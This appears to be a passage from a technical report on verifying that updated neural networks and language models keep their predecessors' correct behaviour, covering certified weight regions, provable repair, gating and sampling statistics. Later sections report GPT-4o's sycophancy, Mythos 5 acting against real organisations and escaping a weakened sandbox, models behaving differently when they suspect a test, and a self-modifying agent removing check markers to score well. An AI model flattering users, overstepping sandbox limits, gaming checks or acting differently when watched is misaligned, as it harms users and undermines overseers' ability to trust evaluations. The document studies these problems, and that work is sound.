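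Elsaleh and colleagues therefore reuse conflicts only between queries on one fixed network, and only when the later query's input region and set of forbidden outputs are each the same or smaller. This still helps after an update, because an owner often runs many related queries on the new network. In searches for the largest distance from a digit image at which the answer stays the same, reuse cut the average time from 316 to 234 seconds. In splitting difficult input regions for a spacecraft docking problem, it cut the time from 84 to 44 seconds.

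Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, examine when such savings disappear. They study templates, which are boxes at an intermediate layer from which the verifier has already proved the property. If a later query's values at that layer fit inside a template, the remaining layers need no further work. Leaving out the overheads, the share of time saved is

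share of queries that fit × share of layers skipped.

If 40% of queries fit a template after layer 2 of 7, the saving is 0.4 × 5/7, or about 29%, minus the time spent making and comparing templates. A template that covers many different queries must allow for every ReLU that any of them leaves undecided, which can make it too loose to prove anything. On some networks, templates slowed verification down. Their tool estimates the benefit from a small sample of queries and skips templates when they wouldn't save time. On average, it was 1.13 times as fast as the existing way of using templates.

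All these methods shorten the check, but the updated network may still fail it. If retraining has broken a listed property, even a perfect record of the old proof can at best help the verifier discover this sooner.

### A certified region of weights

An owner can ensure in advance that an update will pass by working with the weights instead of the inputs. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) computes a set of weight settings around the old network's, each of which gives a network that meets a stated requirement, and then keeps every later update inside that set. The guarantee holds whatever data or training method produces the update.

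The set is a box that gives each weight a lower and an upper limit. To test a box, the method passes each held-out example through the network with intervals in place of weights. This gives a range for each class's score that covers every network in the box. An example passes only if the lowest score in the correct class's range is above the highest score in every other class's range. The share of examples that pass is a guaranteed minimum for the accuracy of any network in the box on the held-out examples. The test takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally.

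The search for a large box uses gradient steps on

size of the box + λ · (allowed loss − average worst-case loss),

where λ rises while the box breaks the requirement and falls while it meets it. Accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the search uses the probability of the right class instead. Afterwards the method certifies the finished box with real accuracy.

To apply an update, the owner trains the network by any method and then moves each weight that is outside its interval to the nearest endpoint. For example, a weight of 0.37 with the interval [0.1, 0.3] becomes 0.3. When the network learns several tasks in turn, each task gets its own box of intervals, and the weights must stay inside all the boxes.

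In the one-dimensional example, suppose only the bias can change and we require 90% accuracy. Every bias from −0.6 to −0.4 meets this requirement, but the method certifies only 80% for the whole interval. A bias of −0.6 misclassifies inputs in [0.5, 0.6) and a bias of −0.4 misclassifies inputs in [0.4, 0.5), and the method counts both sets of errors even though no single network makes both. The largest interval that contains f's own bias and for which the method certifies 90% is [−0.6, −0.5]. If retraining produces B, whose bias is −0.45, the method changes the bias to −0.5, which happens to be the ideal value.

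The requirement in the experiments is an average, so on its face it permits lost answers as long as others make up for them. The calculation gives more than this. The old network lies in the box, so every example that counts as right is one that the old network got right, and no later network in the box can lose it. Hence, on the examples used for the certificate,

share lost ≤ old accuracy − certified accuracy.

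If the old network gets 95% of the examples right and the certificate is 88%, an update can lower accuracy on them by at most 7 percentage points, and the owner can list the 88% that are safe. This is inclusion on a finite list, so it doesn't cover small variations of those examples. The same interval calculation could cover a range of inputs, but the bounds would be looser.

For new inputs from the same distribution, the average guarantee holds with a correction for chance. With N examples and a permitted failure probability β, the owner has to subtract

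√(ln(1/β) / (2N))

from the certified accuracy. For 10,000 examples and β = 5% this is 1.2 percentage points, and for 1,000 examples it is 3.9. The examples used for this certificate should play no part in shaping the box, for the same reason that an owner needs fresh inputs after choosing a network on a test set.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on networks that learned the ten digits two at a time. In the hardest version, where the network has to choose among all the digits seen so far, the method's accuracy was competitive with standard remedies for forgetting, which offer no guarantee. InterContiNet, an earlier method that also confines weights to intervals, often ended up with intervals too narrow for further learning. Storing old examples and recomputing the box from them helped considerably. For small photographs, the researchers trained only the classifier at the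 end of a pretrained network. When the task stayed the same but new kinds of picture arrived, the method was consistently more accurate than the others, though its guaranteed minimum accuracy was lower than the accuracy they achieved in practice.

The fine-tuning tests trained a single linear layer on text representations from five language models to recognise hate speech in one collection of comments. The method then certified a box for that layer. The owner could retrain the layer on five other collections with a guaranteed minimum accuracy on the first, though sometimes with slightly lower accuracy on the new one. Tests that moved from English to other languages gave similar results. The language models stayed frozen in both sets of tests, so the results show that the method works for a small layer attached to a large model. Interval bounds become looser in deeper and wider networks, and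 Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect the early layers of a deep network to have almost no freedom to change.

This kind of certificate helps outsiders only if they can check that the deployed weights lie in the box. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) develops a way to prove, without revealing the weights, that a fine-tuned model differs from a trusted one only by a permitted change, such as one of limited size. A small change in the weights does not by itself guarantee anything about behaviour, but it would if it stayed within a certified region.

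### Repairs confined to a region

A repair method can correct a known fault in a network and prove that the correction holds. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) introduced PRDNN, which changes one layer so that the network meets a specification at stated points or throughout stated flat-sided regions. PRDNN keeps every ReLU in the mode it had in the old network, so the output depends linearly on the changed layer's weights, and a linear program can find the smallest sufficient change. If the program has a solution, the repaired network meets the specification on all the stated inputs.

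The method controls the network's behavior on those inputs but not on others. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, object that changing even one weight can affect the output everywhere. B illustrates this, since it differs from f only in its bias. PRDNN's repaired networks can also jump from one output to another.

Fu and Li's own method, REASSURE, leaves all the old weights alone and adds a patch. It works on a linear region, the set of inputs that put every ReLU in the same mode, where the old network is a simple linear function. There it finds the smallest linear correction p(x) that makes the output acceptable. A support network s(x) equals 1 throughout the region and falls to 0 within a short distance outside it. The repaired network is

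f(x) + ReLU(p(x) + K·s(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + K·s(x) − K),

with K at least as large as the correction ever gets. Inside the region s is 1, the two K terms cancel, and what remains is ReLU(p) − ReLU(−p), which equals p. Where s is 0, both ReLUs output zero and the old network's answer stands.

The same construction can repair the one-dimensional f on [0.5, 0.6], with p = 0.1, K = 0.1 and a support network that falls to zero over a distance of 0.01. The patch then adds 0.1·s(x), so the output on the region becomes x − 0.5, which is never negative. Just below 0.5, the old output is already lower than −0.1 and the patch adds less than 0.1, so those answers remain "negative". The repaired network is therefore right everywhere. With p = 0.3 and K = 0.3, however, the correction is larger than necessary and would also raise the output above zero for inputs from about 0.4935 to 0.5, making right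 answers in the border strip wrong.

With REASSURE, Fu and Li guarantee that a neighbouring region that met the specification before the repair still meets it afterwards, and that regions that don't touch the repaired one keep their outputs. The first guarantee doesn't cover a neighbouring region that only partly met the specification. REASSURE can repair any faulty input, but the patches can be large. A linear region has up to one boundary condition for every ReLU in the old network, and the support network uses two ReLUs per condition. Unless the owner can drop redundant conditions, one patch may need more units than the network it repairs.

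Later work applies similar ideas to other requirements. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a basic method that changes the final layer as little as possible while meeting constraints on whole neighbourhoods of inputs. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) repairs the safety certificate of a controlled system instead of the controller. When a new danger zone appears, the method takes a certificate from a region that is already certified, maps it onto the area around the danger zone and adjusts only the certificate's last layer.

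Small repairs are hard to find in general. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers whether changing at most k weights can make a network meet a specification. This requires searching over both weight changes and inputs, because a change has to work for all inputs. Even when each weight has a finite set of permitted values, the paper places the problem in a class believed to be harder than NP, and conjectures that it is among the hardest problems in that class. REASSURE avoids this difficulty because it can add units, so it doesn't need to find a small change to the existing ones.

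### Keeping the old network behind a gate

The support network acts as a gate that lets a correction through in one place and blocks it elsewhere. An owner can do the same with two complete networks, by keeping f in service and letting g answer only where a gate opens:

answer at x = g's answer if the gate is open at x, and f's answer otherwise.

Gated fusion mixes the two networks' scores, so the new network can influence every answer. With a hard gate, the old network's answer is unchanged for any input where the gate is closed.

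Inclusion for the whole system means that it is right wherever f is right. Where the gate is closed, the system gives f's answer, so nothing can go wrong. Where it is open, the system gives g's answer, so g has to be right if f was. The system therefore satisfies inclusion on X exactly when

for every x in X where the gate is open: if f is right on x, then g is right on x.

The gate must stay closed on every negative flip. To improve on f, it must also open somewhere that f is wrong and g is right. With f and B, a gate that opens only on [0.5, 0.6) gives a system that is right everywhere, although neither network is. If the gate opened from 0.48 instead, the system would be wrong between 0.48 and 0.5, where f is right.

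Two simple ways to satisfy the condition are to open the gate only where f is known to be wrong, or only where g is known to be right. Suppose the owner has proved g right on small regions around a hundred pictures that customers reported as errors, and the gate opens only there. Inclusion then holds over all possible inputs without any proof about f, however badly g performs outside those regions. The gate only has to compare each pixel with an upper and a lower limit, so there is no gate network to verify. But the system improves only on the reported pictures and their near neighbours.

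A gate that depends on f's confidence covers more. If it opens only when f's confidence is below 90%, all the right answers f gives with at least 90% confidence are preserved by construction, but its other right answers can be lost. To protect those as well, the owner has to search for an input where the gate is open, f is right and g is wrong. An exact encoding can describe f, g and the gate together, and a proof that the region contains no such input establishes inclusion there. This again requires knowing the right answer throughout the region.

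Even without a proof, the gate limits how many correct answers the update can lose. If the gate opens on 2% of inputs, the negative flip rate is at most 2%. The owner needs no labels to measure how often the gate opens, though that rate may rise if the mix of inputs changes.

### What the guarantees cost

Certified weight regions restrict what the network can learn next, because they are chosen to protect the old task without information about the new one. In one experiment by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, a network that had learned two digits reached only 20% accuracy on the next two when its weights had to stay in an ordinary box. The search had given most of the freedom to weights that hardly mattered. Accuracy rose to 73% when the researchers froze 82.5% of the weights and used a small sample of the new task to choose which ones to leave free. Without such a sample, the best result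 was 39%. All these figures varied widely from run to run. Knowing roughly what the next update is for can therefore leave the network much more room to learn. If the owner has to prepare for any possible update, the certified network may barely be able to change.

A gated system avoids this restriction because the owner can train g freely, but it grows with each update. If each update puts a new network and gate in front of the previous system, inclusion holds from the first version to the last, but after ten updates the owner maintains eleven networks. A gate that looks only at the input can choose which network to run, so computing time need not grow much. A gate that uses f's confidence has to run f first. Patches accumulate in the same way. The owner can train a single network to replace the whole collection, but that network has no guarantee and must be checked separately. A hard gate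 can also make the output jump at its boundary, which is harmless for a class label but may be dangerous for a steering angle. REASSURE avoids these jumps by fading its patches in and out.

This approach protects only the properties on the owner's list. If the owner of a digit classifier has proved robustness around 1,000 images, an update can preserve all 1,000 results and still misclassify thousands of other images that the old network got right. A requirement on average performance can also hide losses in one group, such as comments in one dialect, unless the owner writes a separate requirement for that group and has enough examples to certify it.

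A property on the list can also be wrong, for example when its region includes an image that people would label differently. Every method that preserves the proof then prevents the new network from correcting the error, as an inclusion check would. To allow the correction, the owner has to remove the property or shrink its region. The guarantee then no longer covers the inputs left out, including those that the old network classified correctly.

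## Comparing versions of large language models

Certified weight regions and gates are easiest to use when a network gives one answer and the owner knows which answers are right. A large language model instead produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different texts, and many of them may be acceptable, just as two programs can both sort a list correctly without sharing a line of code.

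The set S(x) of acceptable outputs is now far too large to list, so the owner needs a procedure for judging each output. The owner can run tests on code, and for a mathematical problem, checking the final number may be enough. Judging advice or tone requires a person or another model, whose mistakes then become part of the specification.

### Inclusion as a condition on probabilities

Let p_f(x) be the probability that the old model's output for prompt x is acceptable, and p_g(x) the same probability for the new model. Inclusion becomes

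for every prompt x in X: p_g(x) ≥ p_f(x) − ε,

where ε is the largest loss the owner will accept on any single prompt. If both models always give the same text for the same prompt, the probabilities are all 0 or 1, and any ε below 1 gives ordinary inclusion. Unlike the definition by Lahiri and colleagues, the new condition lets every model pass against itself, even one that fails on some runs.

Permitted losses can again add up, so ten updates with ε = 0.02 can lower the success rate on a prompt from 90% to 70%. A single ε also doesn't suit every prompt. With ε = 0.05, a model that gave dangerous instructions once in a million attempts could have a successor that gives them once in 20. For such prompts, the owner needs a much smaller ε or a limit on the ratio of the new failure rate to the old one.

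Random sampling also causes flips when the model hasn't changed. If a model succeeds on a prompt 90% of the time, the chance that the first run succeeds and the second fails is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, so comparing the model with itself would show a negative flip rate of 9% on such prompts. The owner can measure this background rate by comparing two runs of the old model. Choosing the most probable token at every step removes most of the randomness, but it tests only one output per prompt, which users of the sampled version may rarely see.

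### How many samples one prompt needs

To find out whether a prompt's success rate has fallen from 90% to 85%, the owner has to sample both models repeatedly. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the standard approximation for the number of outputs from each model is

(1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.9 · 0.1 + 0.85 · 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 680.

The required number grows quickly as the difference shrinks.

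| Old success rate | New success rate | Outputs needed from each model |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | about 200 |
| 90% | 85% | about 680 |
| 99% | 98% | about 2,300 |
| 90% | 89% | about 15,000 |

Comparing the models on 1,000 prompts also produces false alarms, because about 25 prompts will look significantly worse by chance even if nothing has changed. Keeping the probability of any false alarm near 5% takes about 2,100 outputs per prompt from each model, or more than four million in total.

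Estimating the average success rate takes far fewer outputs than estimating the rate for each prompt, because one output for each of several thousand prompts is enough for a good estimate. As with accuracy, though, the average can rise even when the model gets worse on some prompts. If the success rate falls from 90% to zero on 1% of prompts and rises by one percentage point on every other prompt, the average rises by 0.09 percentage points.

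Knowing exactly how a model handles every prompt on a list does not show how it handles other prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to test. A proof also cannot cover a small region around each labelled prompt, as it can for images, because inserting the word "not" can reverse the right answer.

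Suppose a new model writes sound code except when the prompt mentions one date. A test set without that date will not reveal the fault.

### Regressions in released models

*MUSCLE* (2024), a study from Apple, measured negative flips when developers replace one language model with its successor. It trains a compatibility adapter, a small set of added weights intended to keep the new model's answers consistent with the old model's correct ones. Compared with an ordinary update, the adapter cut negative flips by 40% between Llama 1 and Llama 2, and by 39% between two versions of Vicuna. Accuracy also rose in some of these updates, by up to 7%.

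The adapter helped less when the old model was poor. In the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, two small Microsoft models, it reduced flips by only 1% to 5%. On mathematical problems, Phi 1 gave the right final answer 3.4% of the time, so the update could turn at most 3.4% of the answers from right to wrong. The adapter removed 2% of these flips and lowered accuracy. For the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, it removed 29% of the flips and raised accuracy.

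Developers' announcements usually report totals, from which flips can't be recovered. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a test by the models' developer, Anthropic, in which Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities and Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3%. Mythos 5.2 found about 152 more vulnerabilities than Opus 5.5 but missed about 190, and the totals would be the same whether Opus 5.5 had found all of those 190 or none.

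METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". This judgment covers only tasks whose results can be checked. An update can improve on all of those tasks and still make the model worse in ways that nobody is checking.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had generally done well in tests before release, including tests of its behaviour, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the positive signals from users.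 It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

The trial measured whether users liked the answers, and the update may have been an improvement by that measure, but it was a regression by OpenAI's own written principles, which discourage sycophancy. Adding users to the trial would only have measured their approval more precisely, not whether the answers were sycophantic. OpenAI also observed that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, so prompts chosen for older uses could have missed the cases where flattery does the most harm.

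The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Testing each change separately therefore did not show that the combination was safe. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

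Users also differ in which answers they find acceptable. OpenAI noted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, that a single default style could not suit 500 million weekly users. An owner may therefore need several specifications, and an update can satisfy inclusion for one group of users but not for another.

More recent updates have also had mixed results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 finds it broadly comparable to Opus 5 on the standard safety tests. In longer conversations, Opus 5.5 did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. When Anthropic tested it as an agent without production safeguards, it helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. A request to find a weakness in a program can be legitimate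 or malicious, so an update that keeps a model helping when it should can easily make it worse at refusing when it should, or the reverse.

A customer checking for lost answers has to test the whole product, which includes the safeguards and the standing instructions that the developer adds to each conversation as well as the weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same model with different safeguards. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, an older model answers instead. Pogorelec reports that this is Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. This is a hard gate that falls back on an old network, although its purpose is to prevent misuse. Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests, so the newest model now answers some prompts that would have gone to an older one. OpenAI first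 tried to remedy the sycophancy by changing its standing instructions, and restored the old weights afterward.

### Comparing the safety of two versions

When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, its automated assessment found a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception or helping users with misuse, similar to that of Opus 4.8. The following month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

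Nine of 43 is 21%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35%. The sample is too small to give a precise rate, but it shows that the behaviour was common in this setting. A similar overall score at launch had not ruled out a serious fault in one kind of task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

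In November, Anthropic reported a test of models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Pogorelec gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

By the formula used above for a single prompt, around 20 scenarios would be enough to distinguish 39% from 3.1%, but distinguishing 3.3% from 3.1% would take about 120,000. The fall since Mythos 5 is therefore large, while the difference between the two newer models means very little. The figures also don't establish inclusion. If each model ran once per scenario, Mythos 5.2's failures, which make up 3.1% of all scenarios, may all have come in scenarios where Mythos 5 had behaved well.

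The comparison becomes harder to interpret if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Let s be the share of test runs in which it suspects one, u its rate of bad behaviour in those runs and v its rate in the others. The test then measures

s · u + (1 − s) · v,

whereas the rate in ordinary use may be close to v.

Suppose an old model suspects it is being tested in half of its test runs, behaves perfectly in those, and misbehaves in 78% of the rest. Its measured misbehaviour rate is 39%. Suppose its successor also behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, but does so in 96% of runs, and misbehaves in 77.5% of the rest. Its measured rate is 3.1%, more than 90% lower, even though the two models misbehave almost equally often when they don't suspect a test. These rates are invented for illustration, and nothing indicates that the Claude models behave this way.

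The 96% is a real figure from a different test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model could consider this possibility without believing it or acting differently. But the test gives little direct information about v, because there were so few runs in which the model did not consider it.

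Anthropic has tried to measure whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored how far this awareness had shaped a substantive choice (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The score was high in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that these figures don't measure the direction or size of the effect, so readers can't use them to correct the safety results.

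It is not obvious whether a model behaves better or worse when it suspects it is being tested. In AISI's exercise, suspicion went together with worse behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the exercise in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

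That advice is sound for bad results, but good results remain ambiguous. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. Running the same scenarios with and without obvious signs of a test could help separate these explanations. If the new model's advantage persists in the most realistic versions, better training becomes the more likely explanation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of tests more often than the company believes.

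### Proofs about two implementations of one model

Formal comparison at this scale has so far addressed the narrower question of whether two software implementations of the same model, with the same weights, compute the same function. HuggingFace Transformers provides reference implementations, while vLLM rearranges the calculation to serve many users quickly. An error in the rearranged version may produce wrong outputs without a crash or warning. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) presents EMERGE, a tool that checks whether two such implementations are equivalent.

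EMERGE puts the operations of both implementations into one graph and groups those it has shown to be equal, starting with the inputs and weights. In GPT-2, an early language model, one implementation stores a weight matrix with its rows and columns swapped, which EMERGE detects by comparing the numbers. EMERGE then extends the groups layer by layer, since identical operations with equal inputs must have equal outputs.

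Where the operations differ, the tool runs both implementations and looks for intermediate results that match within a small tolerance. It then proposes a general rule that would explain the match and tries to validate it. For example, one implementation of GPT-2 splits a list into pieces of 512 numbers, and the other divides it into three equal parts. The two agree only when the list has 3 × 512 entries, and an SMT solver can prove the rule under that condition. EMERGE can reuse a validated rule in every later layer. The check succeeds when the final outputs are in the same group.

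EMERGE does not prove every rule it uses. vLLM calculates attention with a single specialised routine that the solver can't analyse, so EMERGE tests the rule for that routine on random inputs. The overall verdict is then only as strong as those tests, even though the rest of the argument is formal. In experiments, EMERGE detected 10 of 13 known faults and found eight new problems, which the software's developers confirmed.

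This is equivalence, which is the right requirement here because changing the serving software should not change the answers. It also helps with version comparisons by ruling out the software change as a cause of a regression. But the method relies on matching weights, and retraining alters them, so its first step would fail for an old and a new model. Certified fine-tuning has covered only a small layer attached to a frozen language model. For two differently trained models of this size, inclusion over all prompts can still only be tested on a sample of prompts.

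### Systems that replace themselves

A program that can rewrite its own code needs a rule for deciding when to adopt a new version. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a design with the strictest possible rule. The program contains axioms about its hardware, its environment and its own code, together with a utility function that defines what it should achieve. While one part works on its tasks, another searches for proofs. The program rewrites itself only after finding a proof that

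expected utility of making this change now > expected utility of continuing as before.

Continuing as before includes searching further and perhaps finding a better change later, so the proof must also show that waiting is not worthwhile.

If the axioms are true and the proof system is sound, every change the machine makes raises its expected utility, but it may never make one. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some true statements have no proof in a given system, so the machine may have to skip real improvements. A proof about a deployed language model would also need axioms describing its users and their requests, and nobody knows how to write those axioms.

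Expected utility is an average, so even this rule does not imply inclusion. If the utility is the share of right answers over [0, 1], the machine could replace f with B. To prevent that, the designer would have to build inclusion into the utility function or into the theorem that the machine must prove.

Another difficulty arises when the successor will use proofs to choose its own successor. The first program must then establish in advance that whatever the second one proves is true. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), explain that a consistent proof system of this kind can't establish its own reliability. A simple program that relies on such a system can therefore approve only successors with weaker proof systems than its own, so the proof systems would weaken with each generation. Checking every proposed change directly avoids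 the problem, but only while the original checker still approves each change.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), uses benchmark results instead of proof, on the grounds that proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice. It starts with a coding agent, a program that lets a language model read and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, has it modify its own code and tests the result on programming tasks. The language model's weights never change. The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

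To enter the archive, a new agent only has to run and still be able to edit code. It may score lower than its parent, because a worse agent sometimes leads to a better one later. Agents with higher scores are more likely to be chosen for further modification. The best score can't fall, since the archive keeps the agent that achieved it, but it may overstate that agent's ability. If 80 agents each had a 50% chance of solving each of 200 tasks, the highest score would be about 58% or 59% by chance alone.

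The agents can also learn to score well without doing what the score is meant to measure. In one experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues tried to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool. One agent scored highly by removing the markers that the checking code relied on. A proof would not have helped if the utility function had rewarded the same score.

The later *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025) reports that an agent's own score is a poor predictor of how much its descendants will improve, so it judges each agent by its descendants' results. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets a system rewrite the procedure that proposes changes, and applies this beyond programming. Both still rely on measured performance, so neither can guarantee that a new version will answer correctly everything its predecessor did.

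A statistical rule gives more assurance than a simple comparison of scores, but less than a proof. *SGM* (2025), short for "statistical Gödel machine", accepts a change only when tests show an improvement at a chosen level of confidence, and it limits the risk of error over the whole series of decisions. A simple way to do this is to allow an error probability of 2.5% for the first decision and 1.25% for the second, and to keep halving it, so that the total never exceeds 5% however many changes the system considers. Later decisions therefore need more evidence, and the tenth requires about 3.6 times as many test tasks as a single decision at 5% would.

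With at least 95% probability, such a system never accepts a change that lowers its average performance on the distribution of tasks used for testing. Each update can still make it fail some tasks it previously got right. The designer could also limit these negative flips, but would then have to divide the error probability allowed at each update between two tests, one for average performance and one for flips.
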